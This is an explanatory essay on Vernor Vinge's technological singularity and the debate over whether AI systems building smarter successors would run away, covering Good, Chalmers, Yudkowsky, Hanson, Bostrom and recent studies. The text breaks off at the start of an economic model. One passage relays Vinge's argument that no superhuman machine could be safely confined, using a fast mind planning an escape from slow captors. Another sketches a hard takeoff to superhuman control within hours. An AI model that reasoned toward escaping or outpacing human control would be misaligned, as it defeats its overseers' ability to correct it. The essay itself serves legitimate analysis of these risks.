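# Vinge's two routes to runaway superhuman intelligence, and the evidence on each

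## Vinge's claim and the two routes to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when technology produces intelligence greater than any human's, after which progress is too fast for people to follow or predict. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its modern form. The science-fiction magazine Locus, in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credited him with introducing it. Vinge used the word on a conference panel in 1982 and in a January 1983 column for Omni magazine, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry *Singularity*. He argued for the idea at length at a NASA symposium in March 1993.

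The word "singularity" predates Vinge's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted Ulam but noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas his own idea of the singularity depended on the creation of minds smarter than people.

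### Four ways to get there, and a date

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four developments that might produce such minds:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so close that one may reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
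- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), to contrast it with AI. By the time of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he also counted biological enhancement as IA. The list therefore reduces to two routes, in which either machines surpass people on their own or people surpass their former selves by coupling themselves to machines.

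Vinge's 2008 essay "Signs of the Singularity", in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), added a fifth entry to the list, "Digital Gaia", a world so full of tiny networked processors that the whole becomes a superhuman being. In notes for a 2010 talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of the list one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would come. That argument is weaker than it looks, because having many paths makes the singularity likelier only if they can fail separately, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three all depended on better computer hardware. When he annotated the 1993 essay in 2003 (the notes appear in the reprint, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013)), he added that the biological path also depended on hardware, indirectly.

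Vinge also based his date on hardware. Computing power had grown along a steady curve for decades, and he extended the curve to conclude that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Charles Platt, a friendly critic, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Estimates of how far the hardware had to go varied widely. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

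Vinge never changed the window, which has four years left. He reaffirmed it in 2003, 2008 and 2010, and told an interviewer in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) that, if the event was possible at all, only a civilization-ending catastrophe could delay it past 2030.

### Why progress would speed up

Vinge gives his reason for expecting a runaway in a single paragraph of his 1993 essay. Intelligence drives technical progress, so greater intelligence should drive it faster. Making intelligent things is part of that progress, so the first superhuman minds should produce still more intelligent ones in less time than people needed to produce the first. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had made much the same argument in 1965, and Vinge quoted him.

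Vinge supported this claim with a comparison to evolution. Animal species mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests changes on living bodies. People can ask "what if?" and test changes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people.

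Vinge's argument depends on how quickly each generation can design the next, as some simple arithmetic (not Vinge's) shows. Suppose the first superhuman generation takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Progress then runs away, because the total time never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. If instead the problems get harder as fast as the designers get cleverer, each generation takes as long as the last and progress is steady. If the problems get harder faster than that, progress slows down.

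Vinge assumed that the intervals would shrink. He wrote that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include smarter entities on a shorter time scale, but this is not evidence that it would. The evolutionary analogy makes it plausible that a new kind of mind can outpace the process that made it, but a runaway requires this to happen repeatedly, and people did not go on to make cleverer people at ever shorter intervals. In the email debate *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson reported that both he and the futurist Max More had disputed Vinge's claim about timing.

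### Faster minds and better minds

In arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up, Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind that differs from a human one only in being faster. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would give the prisoner some 2,700 years to plan an escape.

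Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of experience, would produce any human insight. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strongly superhuman minds would be like, but guessed that they would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

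The distinction affects how fast a runaway could go. A researcher who only thinks faster still has to wait for chemical reactions, chip factory construction and long computer runs, so after a certain point extra speed saves little time. A better researcher might choose experiments so well that far fewer are necessary. Vinge's essay treats both kinds as leading to the runaway, but the weak kind could stall waiting for experiments where the strong kind might not.

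### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

In 1993, Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, the route most people imagined. He wrote that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on a working mind should be simpler than figuring out what a mind is and then constructing one. He offered two speculative precedents from biology: A. G. Cairns-Smith's idea that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis's view that mutual dependence between organisms is a driving force in evolution.

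IA was also already under way, mostly without its developers seeing it as such. Vinge counted every improvement in how people find and share information as a small gain over natural intelligence. A person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

Vinge proposed several projects that an ordinary computer science department could carry out. One was to build displays that let a person's intuition guide searches usually left to a machine alone, such as "hill-climbing" (looking for the best combination of many settings by making small improvements). He wanted to combine artists' skills more fully with the capabilities of graphics programs. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, since admitting computers had done so much for AI. In his 2003 notes, he reported that Garry Kasparov had since developed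 such matches and that Good had proposed such teams in 1965.

Other proposals concerned groups. He thought decision-support software behaved too much like an oracle, and that users should guide the program as much as it informed them. Local networks might make a team more effective than any of its members, if designers treated the team as a "combination organism" and gave it suitable rules of order. He thought the Internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list.

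The boldest projects joined computers to nerves. Engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerve and silicon, and artificial limbs gave them a commercial reason. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the Whole Earth Review version of the essay, Vinge wrote that a direct link into the brain seemed feasible if the data rate was low. Because people learn so flexibly, the electrodes might not have to reach exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision works. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. Vinge suggested that the brain might have to grow up around the electrodes, and he proposed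 experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer than AI, but he did not. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, whereas a machine built from scratch might turn out more benign. In the September 2005 talk he was somewhat more favorable to IA, saying it might let researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. That might not slow anything down, but it could leave room for some thought and control. He credited the worry about evolutionary baggage to his friend Mike Gannis, and suggested reducing the danger by encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and by spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. By 2010 he had specified that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came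 abruptly, but that IA could also proceed gradually.

Vinge made a more damaging point in the 2010 notes, about power more than safety. In a partnership of networks and humanity, the human side stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow. The same goes for one person with one computer. The computer improves every year and the brain does not, so the person tends to become the slower part. A designer can avoid this by giving the machine more and more of the thinking, but if that continues long enough, the IA route becomes the AI route.

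### What failure would look like

Vinge took seriously the possibility that runaway superhuman intelligence would never arrive. If machine intelligence proved impossible, or the brain proved vastly more powerful than most people supposed, he expected one sign to be hardware performance leveling off in the early 2000s. Chips grow more complex with each generation, and eventually human designers can't manage that complexity unaided. Vinge argued that if engineers could not automate the design work, progress would stall, leaving some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

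Ten years later he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was software. Even with hardware as powerful as a brain, Vinge wrote in 2003, people might never learn to organize the parts so that they behaved in a superhuman way. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Murphy's counterpoint the best achievable effectiveness of software, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

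*E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant.

Every tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same amount to what software can do. If hardware improves exponentially, software improves linearly, without accelerating.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge described how software failures could end progress in hardware. In his scenario, large software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop buying faster chips because nobody can make use of them, and manufacturers relax their schedules. Moore's law then ends, even though physics might have allowed it to continue. He called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking what had happened to the singularity.

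A plateau caused by unmanageable complexity would be strong evidence against Vinge, but a rising curve is much weaker evidence for him. A chip company can keep its curve rising without any runaway by hiring more engineers and spending more money.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge left the pace vague in his 1993 essay, writing of change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and wondering what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. His later texts distinguish a hard takeoff from a soft one, but the durations vary. In 2003 he described a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control in a few hundred hours, and a soft one as taking decades, perhaps more than a century. In his *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), the hard case lasted a few days or hours and the soft case years. That September he put the hard case at perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors". The interview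 in Roland Berger gives the broadest and most useful division, with a hard takeoff lasting hours to months and a soft one years or decades.

Vinge found the hard case plausible and alarming. *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, a Gizmodo article, quotes him imagining a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. In that passage he gave reasons only for thinking this possible, although Gizmodo told readers that he expected it. He also called it a possibility in a March 2008 interview, which the technologist David Orban published after Vinge's death (Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*). He said in the interview that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought so fast a transition terribly unlikely.

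He again argued by analogy, citing the rise of humans among the animals and the Slammer worm. Slammer was a malicious program that, as Vinge recalled to Orban, reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about 20 minutes. It is good evidence that software can spread fast, but it is no evidence of how fast a program could improve, because it copied itself without getting any better at copying. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view. He expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event", with machines becoming more intelligent generation by generation under ordinary economic pressures.

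In 1993 Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but by 2010 his view had softened. He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, in which a single species left the rest behind. He now thought a better comparison might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared half a billion years ago. On this view, many kinds of mind might emerge together over decades. People and their near-term enhancements would have the advantage of being there first, and might keep up with the early stages and even influence them.

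Speed matters for catastrophic risk because people mostly make dangerous technology safe by finding and correcting its faults. A transition lasting years leaves time to test systems, pass laws and reverse bad decisions, but in one lasting a hundred hours, the first system's faults would probably determine the outcome. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, and thought the most nightmarish hard takeoff would come from an arms race between two states, with people surrendering all judgment in the last few hours. He did not expect a ban to help, because he thought each advance gave such a large competitive advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

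### Loops, automation and runaway

People often call Vinge's idea "bootstrapping", after the image of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. The label came later and does not appear in the 1993 essay, though Vinge said in the interview with Orban that superhuman intelligence on a network might produce "a rapid bootstrap". The term blurs several different claims, and separating them requires knowing roughly how people make AI systems today.

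A modern AI model is a large collection of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next word or fragment, and adjusts the numbers after every batch to make similar predictions slightly better. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training takes huge amounts of computing power.

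AI researchers look for ways to make the process work better. They propose a change to the model, the data or the training method, write the code, test it on a small scale, study the results and decide what to include in the next big training run. Experiment compute is the computing power they use for these tests, as distinct from the power that trains the final model. Much of their success is in improving algorithmic efficiency, so that a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. Some of them work instead on the scaffold, the code around a finished model that controls its search, memory and tools.

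A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output is used to improve the system. An AI model that writes some of its successor's code is part of one. These loops are common and can be very weak. Engineers were already using computers to design chips in 1993, and Vinge mentioned such tools in passing. When AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next round of improvement, the loop is called recursive self-improvement.

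Full automation of AI research would mean that AI systems did all of the work just described, from the first idea to the final judgment, without human researchers. This definition does not specify how fast the results would come.

A runaway, or self-sustaining acceleration, means that progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. Suppose one round of work raises a system's ability by 10 points, and the improved system then adds 5 points in a round of the same length, then 2.5, and so on. This is a feedback loop, but the gains shrink each round and their total never reaches 20 points. If the rounds instead add 10 points, then 12, then 14.4, the loop is also a runaway, because each gain is larger than the last.

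A company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow down, because the remaining ideas were harder to find or because every experiment had to wait for the same chips. A company that doubles its staff and computers every year may also speed up with no loop at all, which is why the definition holds outside inputs fixed. In IEEE Spectrum, the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins argued against the singularity on the grounds that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially, and that there are always limits to this. He saw no reason why intelligent machines should be an exception. In his 1993 paragraph, Vinge went straight from the loop to the runaway. Whether a runaway follows depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, and he did not estimate that.

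## The argument that a smarter system builds a smarter one

### Good's three sentences

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put the argument behind Vinge's paragraph into three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Split into steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
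2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage, but later writers often omit it.

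Good used the word "unquestionably" for the step that most needs an argument, but he didn't give one. He had been just as sure six years earlier, also without saying why, when he wrote that an explosion would "clearly occur" once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one (Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*).

Good's earlier steps support a weaker conclusion. If a cleverer designer can always make a better machine than a less clever one could, then each machine can outdo its maker, and improvement never stops. But the total improvement can still be small if the gains shrink fast enough, so Good also needed the gains to keep their size.

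### Chalmers's missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that would do this. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each holds only if nothing he called a "defeater" gets in the way:

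1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he relied on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

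The third premise is Good's explosion, to which Chalmers added the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. Under the thesis, the best machine it can design is 10 percent better than the best one people could have designed, and the same gain repeats in every generation. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If each gain is only half the previous one, the machines level off about 21 percent above the human level.

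Expressing a gain in intelligence as a percentage requires a scale, and no agreed scale covers both people and machines far beyond them. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to scales that match intuitive judgments of intelligence. Those judgments come from comparing people and animals, so they are of little use for measuring systems far above both.

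He offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that the modest difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but not that the effects repeat, since Turing's computer was no better than Turing at designing computers.

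Chalmers used the term "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He listed disasters, resource shortages, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He thought people or machines were more likely to choose to stop than to be unable to continue. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try it, for fear that another country would build such systems first. Vinge had given the same reason for expecting a ban to fail.

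The clause about resources makes Chalmers's conclusion weaker than Vinge's. If AI systems knew how to design better successors but had to wait years for the chips to run them, Chalmers could call the shortage a defeater and keep his conclusion. But Vinge's runaway would not happen, because progress would move only as fast as the supply of chips.

The conclusion also allows for a slow process, since by "soon after" Chalmers meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. His argument for anything faster relied on machines thinking faster, which he treated as a separate "speed explosion". If designers run on the computers they design, and double the speed of those computers every two years of their own thinking time, then each doubling takes half as long as the last and the whole series is over within four years. This works only if the designers never have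 to wait for anything other than their own thinking.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) responded to 26 commentaries on the paper. He called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### Yudkowsky and the returns on intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, focused on this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He recast it as a question about investment, asking what return an AI system gets when it uses its thinking to make itself think better.

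He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows on its own if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a factor of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The output grew so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without those the factor would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

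Although Yudkowsky did not mean that minds behave like uranium, his example separates two questions that Good and Vinge treated as one. Whether a process runs away depends on the size of the return, but its speed also depends on how long each return takes to arrive. With the same multiplication factor, a doubling could take two minutes or a tenth of a second.

He then described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is well below 1, and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", it is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and growth gradually picks up as machines take over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, because the system can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.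 Quick returns matter because the system can reinvest them. Yudkowsky compared an investment that pays back a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% every hour, which would grow more than 6,000-fold over a year if the gains were reinvested.

He expected the explosion, and his main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. If each increase in intelligence were much harder than the last, natural selection should have slowed as brains improved. He saw no such slowdown. By his rough dating, 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the improvement did not require exponentially more hardware either.

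He drew a subtler argument from brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation makes brains more efficient, a species can either keep the same abilities with a smaller brain or support a bigger one. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, hominid brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

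Yudkowsky accepted that selection for intelligence had probably intensified over the same period, but argued that this could not have hidden much of any increase in the difficulty of further improvements. A mutation that gives a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading throughout a population, and in a population of half a million it takes some 875 generations to do so. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply, most improvements would never have spread.

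The last step of his case compared evolution with a machine that redesigns itself. The evolutionary pressure on brains did not depend on how clever they were. The machine uses its own intelligence to make improvements, so each gain lets it improve faster. He concluded that such a system would either get stuck early or start improving rapidly, with few outcomes in between.

This is a good argument against the view that intelligence must become exponentially harder to improve, but it has a large gap as an argument for an explosion, because evolution is not AI research and the fossil record contains no case of a mind redesigning itself. Natural selection also favors having descendants rather than making discoveries, and the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's favorite example of genius, had one child. Some of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from language, which lets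 people accumulate knowledge across generations, and a species may get that gain only once. Yudkowsky argued both sides of this point at length without settling it, and he admitted that brain sizes are very weak evidence of how large the returns are.

### Hanson and the toolmakers

Robin Hanson, who had disputed Vinge's timing in 1998, argued with Yudkowsky about the same question on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make still better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

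Hanson had in mind the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it amazed a thousand computer professionals with a demonstration that included video conferencing. Hanson thought nobody had come closer to carrying out the UberTool plan. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

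Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones. These small insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a small group that keeps its work secret misses most of them. He also argued that information now leaks so easily between competitors that the leader rarely gets far ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He called the missing factor "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better text editor helps a programmer a little but does not change the programmer's brain. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems would build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

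Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where growth would accelerate. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected a single project to race ahead. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had predicted that the world economy might come to double in anywhere from a month to a year. Hanson's point about small insights is somewhat weaker if AI systems can produce the insights themselves. A company running a million AI researchers would have its own large community of toolmakers, but it would still lack the users, whose complaints and odd requirements lead to many of the small improvements.

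### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put both sides of this dispute into one ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If effort doubles while resistance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. If resistance also doubles, the speed does not change, and if resistance triples, progress slows.

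At first, nearly all the effort to improve the system comes from people. Bostrom called the point where the system starts to contribute most of that effort the "crossover". After that, a smarter system contributes more effort, which makes it smarter still. Whether a runaway follows depends on how resistance to improvement changes along the way. Yudkowsky argues from evolution that resistance does not rise steeply. Hanson thinks the effort stays spread across the economy, so no one system ever contributes much of the effort to improve itself.

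The ratio keeps these claims apart, but it cannot show which is right. No one can observe resistance directly, so researchers have to measure effort and progress separately and infer it from the two, as economists have tried to do for past research.

### Ideas get harder to find

The most direct objection to the explosion is that resistance does climb, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. Yudkowsky's description of the fizzle is an extreme version, in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort, much as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". A machine ten times as capable as its maker would then gain little from that advantage.

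The AI researcher Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's commentators, made the point formally, noting that a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, because he counted a system as a new generation only if it beat the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers McDermott's logical objection but not the worry that gains will shrink. If they shrink below that amount, there are no further generations in Chalmers's sense, and his premise that there will be is false.

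His better replies were that smarter systems could find new methods instead of refining the same one, and that he doubted evolution had brought people near the limit of possible intelligence. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence might change the world if the machines were also much faster and more numerous. He asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years.

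Yudkowsky replies that nearly all the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from human researchers, whose brains stayed the same as they made their discoveries. The history of science therefore shows what happens when problems get harder but researchers do not get smarter, whereas in a loop where each system builds a smarter one, the researchers would improve as well.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and neither side of the debate can settle that by reasoning alone. Progress can also be rapid at first and stall later, when the easy software improvements have run out.

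### Intelligence may not be one quantity

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that Good had treated intelligence as a property of a brain that could be increased on its own. In Chollet's view, intelligence is always specialized for particular problems and depends on a body and an environment as much as on a brain. Most of what people can do comes from language, tools, books and institutions that others built. He argued that no single person has ever designed something more intelligent than a person, that if anything does so it will be a civilization, and that improving one brain within a civilization does not speed up the rest.

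Others have complained that the quantity is unclear. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, objected that Chalmers, in a talk, had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, starts by requiring any such hypothesis to specify a quantity that is supposed to grow.

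Chalmers had anticipated much of this in 2010 by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He needed one ability such that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. Programming is a plausible candidate. He also needed improvements in that ability to lead to improvements in others, such as skill at science. The other abilities can improve in a different machine, since a superb programmer might be poor at chemistry and still write a program that is good at it.

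This reply deals with the complaint about definitions, but it replaces one large assumption with several smaller ones, each of which could fail. Chalmers himself called it a substantive open question how far different abilities go together. A runaway in programming ability alone could greatly improve software while leaving medicine much as it is.

Chollet's point about civilization is harder to answer. Chalmers told a commentator who stressed culture that designers could build it in by surrounding an AI system with other intelligent systems. That is possible, but a culture also contains laboratories, factories and customers, which do not get faster when the software does. Yudkowsky thought culture could not be the full explanation, because chimpanzees with a perfect means of passing on their knowledge would probably still never learn linear algebra. Both points can be true, since better brains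 may be necessary for a runaway without being sufficient for a fast one.

### People and organizations set the pace

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that although AI will keep improving quickly, the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They see such obstacles as problems to work on, and ask how regulators might make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

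The slowness of institutions is a strong objection to Vinge's picture of a world transformed within hours, but a much weaker one to the loop in which each system builds a smarter one. An AI company does not need a clinical trial to try a new training method on its own computers, and it can adopt the method the same day. AI could therefore become far more capable before it has much effect on hospitals and courts. That is little comfort to anyone worried about catastrophe, because institutions that are slow to use AI may be just as slow to control it.

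The same group also has doubts about the loop itself. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks that a computer can score, and Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and further computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers outright, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When reviewing software criticized their work, they added caveats instead of trying something new.

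Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and different software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures. If the pattern holds, the loop still depends on people to judge what to try. It would depend on them less as soon as better models learned to make those choices, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026 and doesn't establish a permanent limit.

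### When one part does not improve

Chalmers's argument allows for Vinge's second route. He counted people with brain implants, and people who rely closely enough on outside technology, as partly artificial systems, so a sufficiently enhanced person could be the first AI+. But he expected this to be "at best a first stage", because biological tissue is slow and the brain's layout may limit what it can think. He thought designers would eventually replace the biological core or build something new without one.

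A fixed part of the design process limits the gains from faster computers. Suppose a person and a computer together need ten months to design the next computer, five for the person's thinking and five for the machine's calculations. A computer ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half months, and even an infinitely fast one cuts it only to five. Good's reasoning still holds for the first step, since a person with a better tool can design a better tool, but it fails to repeat because only the computer has improved.

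The person's share of the work could fall below five months, because better tools can make an hour of thought more valuable. For example, they can show an engineer at once which of a hundred designs will fail. Engelbart was betting on this, so his team was an early test of Vinge's route as well as of Hanson's imaginary company. But the team was short of money, and its results are weak evidence about modern tools. Human history is a longer test, because for centuries people with much the same brains have used better and better tools to make better tools. The result has been growth at a fairly steady rate. Yudkowsky suspected that if brains stayed as they are and no AI surpassed them, technology might change the world about as much between 2000 and 2100 as it had in the previous century.

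The alternative is to improve the brain itself, but the length of each cycle is a problem even if the returns are large. Children with genetically improved brains would need about twenty years to grow up before they could join the research. Implants might be quicker, but they would have to improve how the brain reasons, which is much more than passing information in and out. Yudkowsky remarked that new thinking algorithms do not transfer easily to "human brains with no USB ports". He expected people to be left behind even if the gains spread freely among many machines, because improving another machine would nearly always be the better investment.

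A system that couples a person with a machine can escape this by giving the machine more of the thinking, but Vinge recognized in 2010 that doing so gradually leads to the machine-only route. While the person remains essential to the work, the argument for a runaway is much weaker than it is for machines alone.

### How far reasoning goes

Nothing in logic or computer science rules out a machine designing a better designer, and attempts to prove the loop impossible have not succeeded. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a higher computational class, meaning one that can solve problems they cannot. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a machine of a higher class. Everything from a mouse to Einstein may fit within a single class, and there is no sign that people are near the top of it.

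Logic also can't show that the gains will add up. After Chalmers gave a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that Good's argument works equally well for schools. Suppose a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the argument goes, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would then unquestionably be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same steps as Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested that it fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and because pupils' brains can hold only so much. Both explanations rely on facts about teachers and pupils that can't be derived from the argument.

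Fermi understood what neutrons do inside uranium, which let him calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no such knowledge about minds. He ended by asking researchers to write down exactly how much they thought each investment in intelligence would return, so that evidence could start to prove some of their estimates wrong.

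## Mathematical models of when the loop runs away

Economists had an equation for weighing research effort against rising difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas, and many recent models of a runaway start from it. For AI research, it relates algorithmic efficiency (*A*), research labor (*R*) and the speed at which efficiency improves:

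speed of improvement = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

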